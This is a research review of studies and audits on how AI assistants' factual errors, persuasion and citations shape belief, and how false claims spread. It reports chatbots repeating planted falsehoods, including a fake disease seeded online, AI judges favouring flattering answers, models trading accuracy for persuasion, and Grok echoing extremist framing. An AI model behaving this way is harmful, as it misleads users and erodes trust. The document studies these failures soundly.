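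People who have read that a claim was wrong may still use it when they reason about the same events. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies of this in 2020 and found a small remaining effect on average, a correlation of about 0.05. It was larger when people had met the falsehood several times or when the correction came late. On average, corrections work quite well for people who see them, but someone who acts on an AI assistant's wrong answer will often never see one.

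### When the assistant is wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Some participants could consult a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong. Every participant could decline to answer.

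In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with AI available. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People must therefore have given up some answers they would have got right on their own.

Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, an error cost ratio of 1, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. In the same experiment, participants with AI got 17% right and declined 2%, so they would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions. Those without AI would have lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The money made people consult the AI slightly less and follow it less often. In a later version, the advice appeared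 automatically, and people still declined only 7% of the questions when money was at stake.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough. Their experiments don't test this, because nobody received the same wrong advice in clumsy English. People may instead have assumed that the AI was right. The researchers also chose questions the model would get wrong, so the results show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often they get it.

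*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Jones, Wong and colleagues, describes an experiment on whether repeated errors make people warier. Students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers told the model which one to defend. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

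When students never saw the correct answers, the assistant's past accuracy made almost no difference to how often it persuaded them. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded them 90% of the time if it had been right in the previous four and 89% of the time if it had been wrong in all four. When students saw the correct answer after every conversation, these figures were 95% and 61%.

The students were unsure about the fifth question, so it was easy to give way to the assistant. A follow-up with 420 students instead used the question that each had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). After the assistant had been wrong four times, it still talked 48% of the students who had received no feedback out of the right answer, and 21% of those who had received feedback.

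The follow-up also contains evidence that discussion can help readers. Some students had no conversation and saw only a line naming the supposedly correct answer. The figures below cover cases from the first four rounds, without feedback, in which the assistant disagreed with the student.

| Form of advice | Students who accepted a true answer | Students who accepted a false answer |
|---|---|---|
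| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Conversation raised acceptance of false answers by 16 percentage points and of true answers by 56. Students could apparently tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, at least on questions they felt they knew. The comparison is exploratory, and the true answers all came from an assistant that was always right, so growing trust in it may have contributed to the larger increase. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that persuasive prose mainly increases belief in false statements.

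### Explanations, source links and doubt

An assistant can give users more to judge by, such as reasons, links or a statement that it is unsure. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested reasons and links. They gave each of 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, along with responses from a made-up assistant called Theta. Half the responses were wrong. The table gives the share of people who ended up agreeing with Theta.

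| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. They also made people more confident in wrong answers and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. There were only two options, so anyone persuaded to accept a right answer gave up a wrong one, and vice versa. On these figures, adding an explanation does more good than harm if the assistant is right more than about 30% of the time. If those people would otherwise have stayed undecided, and a wrong belief does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is about 56%.

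Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with such answers less often than with wrong answers whose explanations were consistent, but they still agreed 70% of the time.

Source links did better, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But most people (189 of 308) never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the answers right, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who click may be more careful in general. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not true of every link an assistant supplies.

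Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Developers who want citations to reduce false belief therefore have to make sure that the citations support the answer, and preferably that people open them.

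Kim and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and report that highlighting doubtful passages or adding expressions of doubt helped users rely on answers more appropriately in some forms but not in others. The 2023 experiment on tone is somewhat encouraging, because the workers' error counts came closest to the researchers' when the text was cautious. But a system that sounded equally doubtful about everything would also make people distrust its true claims, so doubt is most useful when it appears mainly where the system is likely to be wrong.

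### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

Training a model to be convincing can make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The models argued for a set position, and people rated their agreement with it before and after. The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a smaller set (a correlation of 0.84).

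Telling the model to give facts and evidence was the most persuasive technique. It shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values did less well. But asking for facts also made some models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it had other instructions.

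The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive settings.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| False claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

If a false belief does three times as much harm as a true belief does good, a conversation must be 75% accurate to break even. The average conversation is 84% accurate, and the most persuasive one about 70%. If people believed every claim, and each true belief counted as +1 and each false one as −3, the average conversation would score about +2 and the most persuasive one about −4. The most persuasive conversation contains three times as many true claims as the average one, but seven times as many false ones.

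The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its accuracy fell slightly further but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The models persuaded people mainly by making more claims, and apparently made more mistakes in the process.

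Training some of the models on successful past conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 points and left their persuasiveness roughly the same, so accuracy and persuasion need not conflict. The experiment measured political opinions rather than belief in particular claims, so it can't show how many of the false statements people remembered or accepted.

### Do people discount AI, or abandon it after an error?

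If people already distrust machines, they may believe fewer false claims than these results suggest. The best-known evidence of this distrust is a 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. It found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Jennifer Logg and colleagues later described an opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", where people follow advice more readily if it comes from an algorithm.

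In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who received the same instructions about which answer to defend. The AI persuaded people in 83% of the conversations and the human advisers in 65%. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had. Afterwards, 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI, so recognising it evidently didn't stop them from following its advice.

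Participants were less persuaded by GPT-5 after seeing it make errors. Everyone in this experiment learned the right answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time before, but only 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the same difference in accuracy hardly mattered (51% and 45%). This resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described, although the AI with the mixed record was still at least as persuasive as a person.

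Visible errors may not put people off for long. In the translation pilot, trust recovered fully after one more good passage. When people do abandon a system, they lose its true answers as well as its false ones. If the system was mostly right, that loss is a further harm caused by the error, and a count of false beliefs alone would not include it.

### Better checking or a heavier weight?

Companies use ratings from paid workers to compare and train models. If the workers reward style and overlook errors, factuality counts for less than anyone intended. This is a good reason to correct the balance, but giving more weight to the workers' factuality ratings won't necessarily correct it. In the experiment on tone, the workers rated the assertive texts as the most accurate, although these had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones. Giving those ratings more weight would have favoured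 the assertive style even more.

Asking the workers to judge accuracy separately may not help either. When Wu and Aji tried this, short correct answers scored 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors scored 955. So the first remedy has to be better checking. Experts are better at it, but they are expensive and can't read every answer an assistant gives.

Automatic judges are cheaper but have their own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of language models with those of people and found that the models favoured long and vague answers more often. The models also chose the answer that flattered or agreed with the user roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

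A judge that can detect errors may still give them too little weight. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 to judge accuracy alone, ungrammatical answers scored far higher than answers with major factual errors, 1018 to 794. When they asked for one overall verdict, the answers with factual errors scored higher, 861 to 771. In some of its written reasons, GPT-4 identified the errors but still chose the longer answer. Better error detection would not have changed those verdicts, but giving more weight to the accuracy ratings could have.

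The experts needed less correction because they rated answers with major errors well below those with bad grammar without being told to. They were more lenient about minor errors, such as invented names or wrong numbers, and rated a long answer with about three of them almost the same as a short answer with none (1024 and 1029). Rating the two about equally may make sense for advice about stress, where the extra detail is useful and a wrong name does little harm, but it would be a poor choice for a news report, where names and numbers are much of what readers want.

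## Audits of deployed systems: how often the answers are wrong

In the experiments with readers, researchers usually supplied the errors themselves. Audits of assistants already in use report error rates from under 5% to over 80%, depending largely on what the auditors ask and what they count as an error.

### News questions from 22 broadcasters

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits of news answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them for difficulty. Some broadcasters added their own questions, which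 brought the total to more than 3,000 answers. 271 journalists marked the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities, without knowing which assistant had written each one.

Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The sourcing problems were mostly failures of faithfulness, such as a claim that the linked page did not support or an answer with no source, so the accuracy figure is the best measure of factuality. It ranged from 18 to 22% across the four assistants. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15 to 24% for the others. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue would be about 34%.

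Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April, and Copilot also gave the date of his death. Perplexity told the Czech broadcaster that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but no Czech law covers it. Assistants also altered or invented quotations, and 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes had a significant problem with them. The journalists reported that checking a single answer could take hours, which few users would spend.

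These figures are shares of answers rather than claims, so an answer with one serious error among 20 claims counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. Factual precision could therefore be well above 80%.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, and comparing its answers from the two rounds suggests some progress.

| BBC answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
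|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 12% | 3% |

The improvement in accuracy is the least certain of these. The rounds covered 362 and 237 answers, so the 6-point difference is within the margin of error of about 7 percentage points. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The questions may also have been easier in the second round, because the organisers had to finalise them further ahead and so included fewer fast-moving stories. On the other hand, the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and only free ones in the second, which may have made the improvement look smaller.

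Public broadcasters have an interest in the result because assistants compete with them for audiences. The same publication also asks regulators to consider how easily people can find the broadcasters' content. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one over another, but they could still have judged all four too harshly. The broadcasters did help the assistants by lifting the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies away from their articles.

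### False claims and the end of refusals

Analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims, pick ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to the leading chatbots in three ways. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the prompts imitate a neutral user, a user who assumes the claim is true, and someone who wants to produce misinformation. The analysts then record whether the chatbot repeated the claim, refuted it or gave no answer.

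The best-known result comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which found that the share of prompts that drew a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links the two changes, because chatbots that had once cited a training cut-off or avoided a sensitive topic could now search the web, where they often picked up the false claim. Rates varied widely among chatbots in August 2025, from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi (Euronews, 2025).

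The EBU audit found a similar fall in refusals, from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the second. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that answering more questions and searching the web also made the chatbots more useful for some prompts. In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged that its broader "fail rate", which counts a non-response as just as bad as a false answer, had improved from 49% to 35%. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised also penalise the two equally.

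Two more audits show how much the figures can change within a few weeks. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) gives the results for June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives those for July.

| Month | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Refuted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
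| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The error cost ratio, r, helps compare the chatbots of August 2024 with those of August 2025. Suppose each refutation earns one point, each repeated falsehood loses r points, and a non-response earns nothing. Per 100 prompts, the 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18r and the 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35r, so the older ones do better whenever r is above about 0.8. At a ratio of 3, the scores are −3 and −40, so by this count users were much worse off after the chatbots stopped declining to answer.

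But the result reverses if the comparison ends a month earlier. July 2025 scores 75 − 20r, which is higher than August 2024's score at any ratio below 12. NewsGuard suggested that July's result was better than June's because there was less breaking news. Each audit tests only ten claims, so one claim that every chatbot gets wrong can add 10 percentage points to the rate. The audits therefore show that chatbots often repeat falsehoods in response to this kind of prompt, but they are weak evidence that this became more common.

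Later results don't establish a trend either. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard repeated the test in May but gave no overall rate on the public page. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, ran its own check in August and found that several models gave false information about claims circulating online, even after Full Fact had published articles about those claims.

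Critics object that the leading and malicious prompts are designed to draw out falsehoods. NewsGuard replies that real people ask such questions. The malicious prompts complicate the count because some of the non-responses in 2024 may have been sensible refusals to write propaganda. But they don't always raise the error rate. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports results by prompt type for the free version of Claude on 20 false claims from Russian and pro-Iranian sources. Claude repeated the false claim in 7 of 40 answers (17.5%) to the neutral and leading prompts, and in 2 of 20 answers (10%) to the malicious ones.

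### Questions with a false premise

A mistake in a question seems to matter more than harmful intent behind it. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on both kinds of question. Over 14 days in February 2026, they used each day's BBC News stories in six languages to make a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each about a detail such as a figure, a place or a name.

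Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, led by Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. When the researchers altered a fact in the question, as a user might by misremembering a story, models that had scored 88 to 96% fell to between 19 and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the altered fact 64% of the time.

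The scores on the unaltered questions probably slightly overstate how accurate the assistants are for real users. Real users don't get five options to choose from, and the best systems scored 11 to 13% lower when they had to answer in their own words. BBC stories are also easy to find on the web. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions as well as answering them, which may have given it a small advantage. But the models tested are newer than those in the EBU audit, and the results suggest that a good assistant now gets most simple facts in the news right.

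Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbots found the wrong article or missed the relevant one. When they found the right article, they almost always answered correctly. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi (79%, against 89 to 91% in the other languages), partly because the chatbots turned to English sources that gave different details. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

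### Chatbots against search engines

Someone who gives up an assistant with an error rate of 20 or 30% will get information elsewhere, and that may be wrong too. The most widely repeated falsehood in NewsGuard's June 2025 audit was that a Chinese military cargo plane had flown into Iran. Six of the 11 chatbots presented it as fact. But Talbot and Olson report that The Telegraph and News.com.au, which NewsGuard rates as fairly reliable and highly reliable respectively, had also spread the claim.

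Few audits make this comparison directly. One exception is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, an experiment by the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. In July 2026, they took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

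The chatbots refuted the false stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the mistake. They also left falsehoods entirely unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, although they still refuted most of the stories overall. Google's summaries usually refuted them, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

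NPR found the same rate of refutation, three quarters, that NewsGuard had found in July 2025, but presented it as surprisingly good news. The tests are not identical, since NPR left out the malicious prompts, but much of the difference in tone arises because NewsGuard's monitor compares chatbots with perfect performance, while NPR compared them with a page of links.

NPR's comparison used lenient standards for both search engines and chatbots. A search failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood without criticism, so a user might easily click on a wrong link on a page that passed. The leniency toward search engines makes the chatbots' lead more impressive, but a chatbot passed if it challenged the story at all. Meta AI wrongly told its user that a French magazine had reported thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, and first expressed doubt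 in the sixth paragraph. The test didn't measure what users would have believed after reading the search results or the chatbots' answers.

Ordinary search does better than chatbots at some other tasks. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* gave chatbots excerpts from articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Google could trace each excerpt within its first three results, so a user who relied on a chatbot could miss a source that an ordinary search would have found.

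The NPR result also deserves some weight because the organisations that produced it had an interest in a worse result for the chatbots. NPR had taken part in the EBU audit, and NewsGuard makes money from concern about false claims.

### Google's summaries and the arithmetic of scale

Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. The start-up Oumi tested them for The New York Times by searching for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, the benchmark that Kalai and colleagues used. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model.

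Google handles roughly 5 trillion searches a year. If 9% of them produced a wrong answer, that would be 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour. At the earlier error rate of 15%, it would be about 86 million an hour.

This calculation assumes that every search shows an Overview, which is false. Google showed one for 27 of the 30 questions in NPR's test, but the EBU's organisers left Overviews out of their audit because Google often did not show them for news questions. Many searches are also not for facts, such as when someone types a shop's name to reach its website.

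The calculation also assumes that people's questions are as hard as the benchmark's. SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are probably harder than most. Google's spokesman, Ned Adriance, said that the study had "serious holes", that SimpleQA contains errors, and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. Oumi used an AI model to check the answers, and that model can make mistakes. On the other hand, the calculation may understate the error rate, because SimpleQA was meant for models without web access and is easier for those that can look up the answers.

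If one search in five showed an Overview and 3% of those were wrong, there would be about 3.4 million wrong Overviews an hour. Both rates are guesses, but they show that the estimate could fall by more than 90% and still be in the millions. Far fewer people would be harmed, because many users don't read the summary, don't believe it, or don't act on it.

By the break-even formula, an answer that is right 91% of the time is worth believing unless an error does more than about ten times as much harm as a true answer does good. The formula compares the Overview with no answer. Oumi did not test whether the same users would have done better with ordinary links, so we can't tell from its figures whether Overviews increase or reduce the number of false beliefs.

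The answers also became harder to check as they became more accurate. The linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. A Washington University in St. Louis paper cited by NPR found a lower rate, with about one in nine claims in the Overviews unsupported by the cited sources. Counting single claims tends to produce lower rates than counting whole answers, because one unsupported detail means the whole answer is not fully supported.

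### Accurate statements in misleading answers

An assistant can also mislead people without stating anything false. Jordaan (August 2026) argued in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that recent tests had found chatbots getting the facts right but failing on context and judgement. The original publications only partly support this, because the three teams measured different things.

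Two Norwegian companies, Factiverse and Revontulet, tested nine chatbots on the attacks of 22 July 2011, in which a far-right extremist killed 77 people (Vatndal, Setty and colleagues, 2026, *Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots*). Analysts wrote 104 prompts in both English and Norwegian. Some were plain factual questions, and others contained a conspiracy theory or a false assumption. Two AI models graded the 5,616 answers against a criterion written for each prompt.

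The chatbots passed between 64% and 96% of the time. They usually stated the basic facts correctly and rejected the conspiracy theories, but some then repeated the same ideas in milder words. One chatbot, xAI's Grok, wrote that "nationalist perspectives correctly identify selective application of collective blame". A fact-checker could mark little in that sentence as false, but it lends credibility to the killer's ideology. Several chatbots also accepted or failed to correct a false claim that the attacker had no ties to a political party.

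The pass rates are approximate, because the two graders differed by as much as 17 percentage points, about half the gap between the best and worst chatbots. The more lenient grader was itself a version of Grok. Factiverse sells tools for detecting false claims, and the companies have not released the full data.

The second team is from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) examined the risk that chatbots and AI companions could help to radicalise their users. According to Jordaan, the researchers simulated conversations with ten chatbots and companions that drifted towards extremist views, and the safeguards hardly strengthened as the prompts became more extreme. That is a serious problem, but the study didn't measure factual accuracy. The third team is NewsGuard,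 whose monitor counts the falsehoods that chatbots repeat. Its result of more than 28% means that chatbots often got the facts wrong, rather than getting them right but leaving out the context.

### Which errors could cost someone a vote

Election audits come closer to measuring severity, because the consequences for a voter who follows bad advice are fairly clear. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), another ISD team collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026. The questions covered topics such as registration, identification and postal voting in ten American states. After an AI model made a first pass, analysts compared the answers with official sources.

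| Answers to ordinary voting questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

Most of the remaining answers were correct but incomplete. The team singled out the 12% as those that could seriously mislead an English-speaking voter. But under its own marking rules, an incomplete answer omits a required step and so could also lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Another 16% of the English answers were incomplete in this sense, and nearly all of them would pass if scored only on factual precision.

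The models did much better on questions built around false or misleading claims, such as allegations of voting-machine fraud. In English, none affirmed such a claim more than 4% of the time. Results on altered news questions were worse, perhaps because small mistakes about yesterday's news have no published rebuttals, while well-known election rumours have many.

Accuracy varied widely between assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary questions in English, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. The team asked each question once, so small differences may be due to chance. It also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where errors are more likely, and reached five of the models through developers' software rather than the apps that voters use.

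Other election audits have produced very different results. A Forum AI study, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of answers failed. States United's *AI and Elections* found that answers to voters had become more accurate, but that chatbots directed people to their state's website less than half the time. Depending on the audit and what it counts as a failure, the failure rate for election answers ranges from about one in eight to nine in ten.

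Even a consistent count of errors would not measure their harm. Two of Muse Spark's answers gave Election Day as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November. A voter who believed either answer would have arrived a day too late to vote. In Oumi's test, an AI Overview gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986, and that also counted as one wrong answer.

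## Studies of spread and exposure: whether false statements harm societies disproportionately

Auditors count wrong answers, but the harm to a society also depends on how far each false claim spreads. If people pass on false claims more readily than true ones, an error rate of 10% could mean that well over 10% of what people read is false. The best-known evidence that people do this comes from Twitter before AI assistants.

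### True and false news on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced claims that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to one of the organisations' websites, found the tweet each reply was answering, and collected its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 "cascades" (unbroken chains of retweets from a single original tweet), which some 3 million people had spread between 2006 and 2017.

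The researchers measured each cascade's size (how many people took part), depth (how many retweets separated the last person from the original tweet) and breadth (the largest number of people at any one depth). They also measured how far a claim had passed from person to person, rather than from one popular account to its followers. False claims scored higher on every measure. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades often reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

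The people who spread false news had fewer followers and tweeted less than those who spread true news, so popular users don't explain why false news spread more. After controlling for factors like these, the researchers found that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one. Automated accounts don't explain the difference either, since removing them left the main results unchanged.

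The choice to compare single cascades rather than whole stories may matter more. If ten people separately tweet a story and nobody retweets them, the story has ten cascades of one person each. True stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades, so this comparison may understate how many people saw the biggest true stories.

The sample is also unusual because fact-checkers pick claims that are in dispute. The study therefore compares disputed claims that turned out to be false with disputed claims that turned out to be true. It leaves out ordinary news, which can spread very widely without anyone needing to check it. Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and had three students check 13,240 further cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined. False claims again spread further. But the students found those cascades with a program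 designed to detect rumours, so the second sample probably left out most uncontested news too.

A different way of choosing claims reverses the result. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, studied 15,256 tweets that volunteers had labelled in Birdwatch, the pilot of Community Notes. Misleading tweets got about 37% fewer retweets than those labelled not misleading, after adjustment for the author's followers and similar factors. The researchers think this is partly because volunteers tended to check influential accounts, while professional fact-checkers look more at claims from obscure ones. But the volunteers labelled only 872 tweets as not misleading, and these may be unusual, since few people write a note defending a tweet that nobody doubts. By contrast, *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social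 Media* (2022) reports that false rumours about COVID-19 were more viral on average than true ones.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed Twitter data by comparing only true and false cascades of the same size. The differences in depth and breadth disappeared. If a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, for example, their patterns of spread looked the same (Stanford University, 2021). People who see a false story seem to be more likely to pass it on than people who see a true one, but the two kinds of story don't otherwise spread differently.

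If false claims spread further than true ones, a collection of claims must be more accurate to break even. Suppose a false claim does three times as much harm as a true one does good. The collection then breaks even at 75% accuracy if all the claims reach the same number of people. If each false claim reaches 70% more people than a true one, the break-even point rises to about 84%. If each reaches 37% fewer, it falls to about 65%. These figures count retweets as readers, and they apply only to claims that travel separately, because an error within an article has the same readers as the true sentences around it.

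### Why this matters for novelty

Vosoughi and colleagues also tested whether false claims were more novel than true ones. They compared the claims that about 5,000 users had retweeted with a sample of the tweets each user had seen in the previous 60 days. They used a statistical model to sort the tweets into 200 topics, and counted a claim as novel if its mix of topics differed from that of the tweets the user had seen. False claims were more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

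The researchers say they cannot claim that novelty causes retweets. To show that, someone would have to vary a claim's novelty while keeping everything else the same. They also measured novelty by topic rather than by fact, so a startling new claim about vaccines would score low on novelty for someone whose feed was already full of posts about vaccines.

But even if novelty doesn't cause sharing, its association with falsehood means that rewarding novelty can increase the share of errors. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 news items, of which 90 are true and 10 are false. Half of the false items are surprising, but only a fifth of the true ones are. An editor who runs only the surprising items will print 18 true ones and 5 false ones, so the share of false items rises from 10% to about 22%. The editor can avoid this by checking that items are true before choosing among them for novelty.

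### Machine-written news in a simulated recommendation system

Recommendation software also affects what people read. In *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) simulated how machine-written fake stories might affect a news recommendation system. They took real and fake stories from GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity news, and records of who had shared them on Twitter. They trained two recommendation programs to predict which story a user would respond to next, then had each program rank lists with equal numbers of real and fake stories.

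Next, the researchers added versions of the stories written by two small language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini. The models paraphrased the fake stories, rewrote them to be more convincing, or wrote new articles from their titles and main content. The table shows the share of the top five places that went to real news in one of the two programs. The other program gave similar results.

| Fake stories in the list | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o mini |
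|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Paraphrases added | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| More convincing rewrites added | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| New articles added | 53.2% | 55.2% |

Real news's lead over fake news shrank every time, and it disappeared with Llama's more convincing rewrites. When machine-written stories replaced some of the human-written ones in the programs' training data, the lead over the more heavily rewritten fakes shrank further.

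However, the comparison was slightly unfair to real news. The researchers had the models only paraphrase the real stories, because a freer rewrite might have made them false. In the one test that treated real and fake stories alike, real news still led by 6 to 8 percentage points in this program, down from 13.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the programs rank predictable text higher. Both programs process the stories with BERT, an older language model, and the machine-written fakes were more predictable to BERT than the human-written stories. If this explanation is right, fluent machine prose can reach a larger audience before any human has judged it. The same would apply to true stories, and machine-written versions as a group took more than half of the top places in every test in which they were first added to the lists.

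A simulation like this can show that a mechanism works in particular programs with particular stories, but not how often it operates on real platforms, where moderators remove some fakes and rankings also depend on factors such as popularity. No humans read the rankings, so the experiment couldn't measure effects on belief. The fakes were also deliberate, whereas most of an assistant's errors are accidental.

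### AI errors that return as sources

An AI assistant's mistake usually reaches one reader, but it can reach many more if that reader publishes it and other people or AI systems then use it as a source.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) describes a Swedish experiment that tested part of this loop. Researchers at Gothenburg University invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot then presented the disease as real. The papers were obviously fake, since they credited funding to the Lord of the Rings and thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

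The hoax also fooled some scientists. The nursing website Nurse.org reports in *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* that three researchers in India cited the fake papers in an article for *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, which retracted it after the hoax came out. If nobody had noticed, later papers could have cited their article, and the disease would have appeared to have several independent sources. Almira Osmanović Thunström, who worked on the experiment, told the fact-checking site SEE Check that checking a source used to take a step or two and now means going into "a real rabbit hole".

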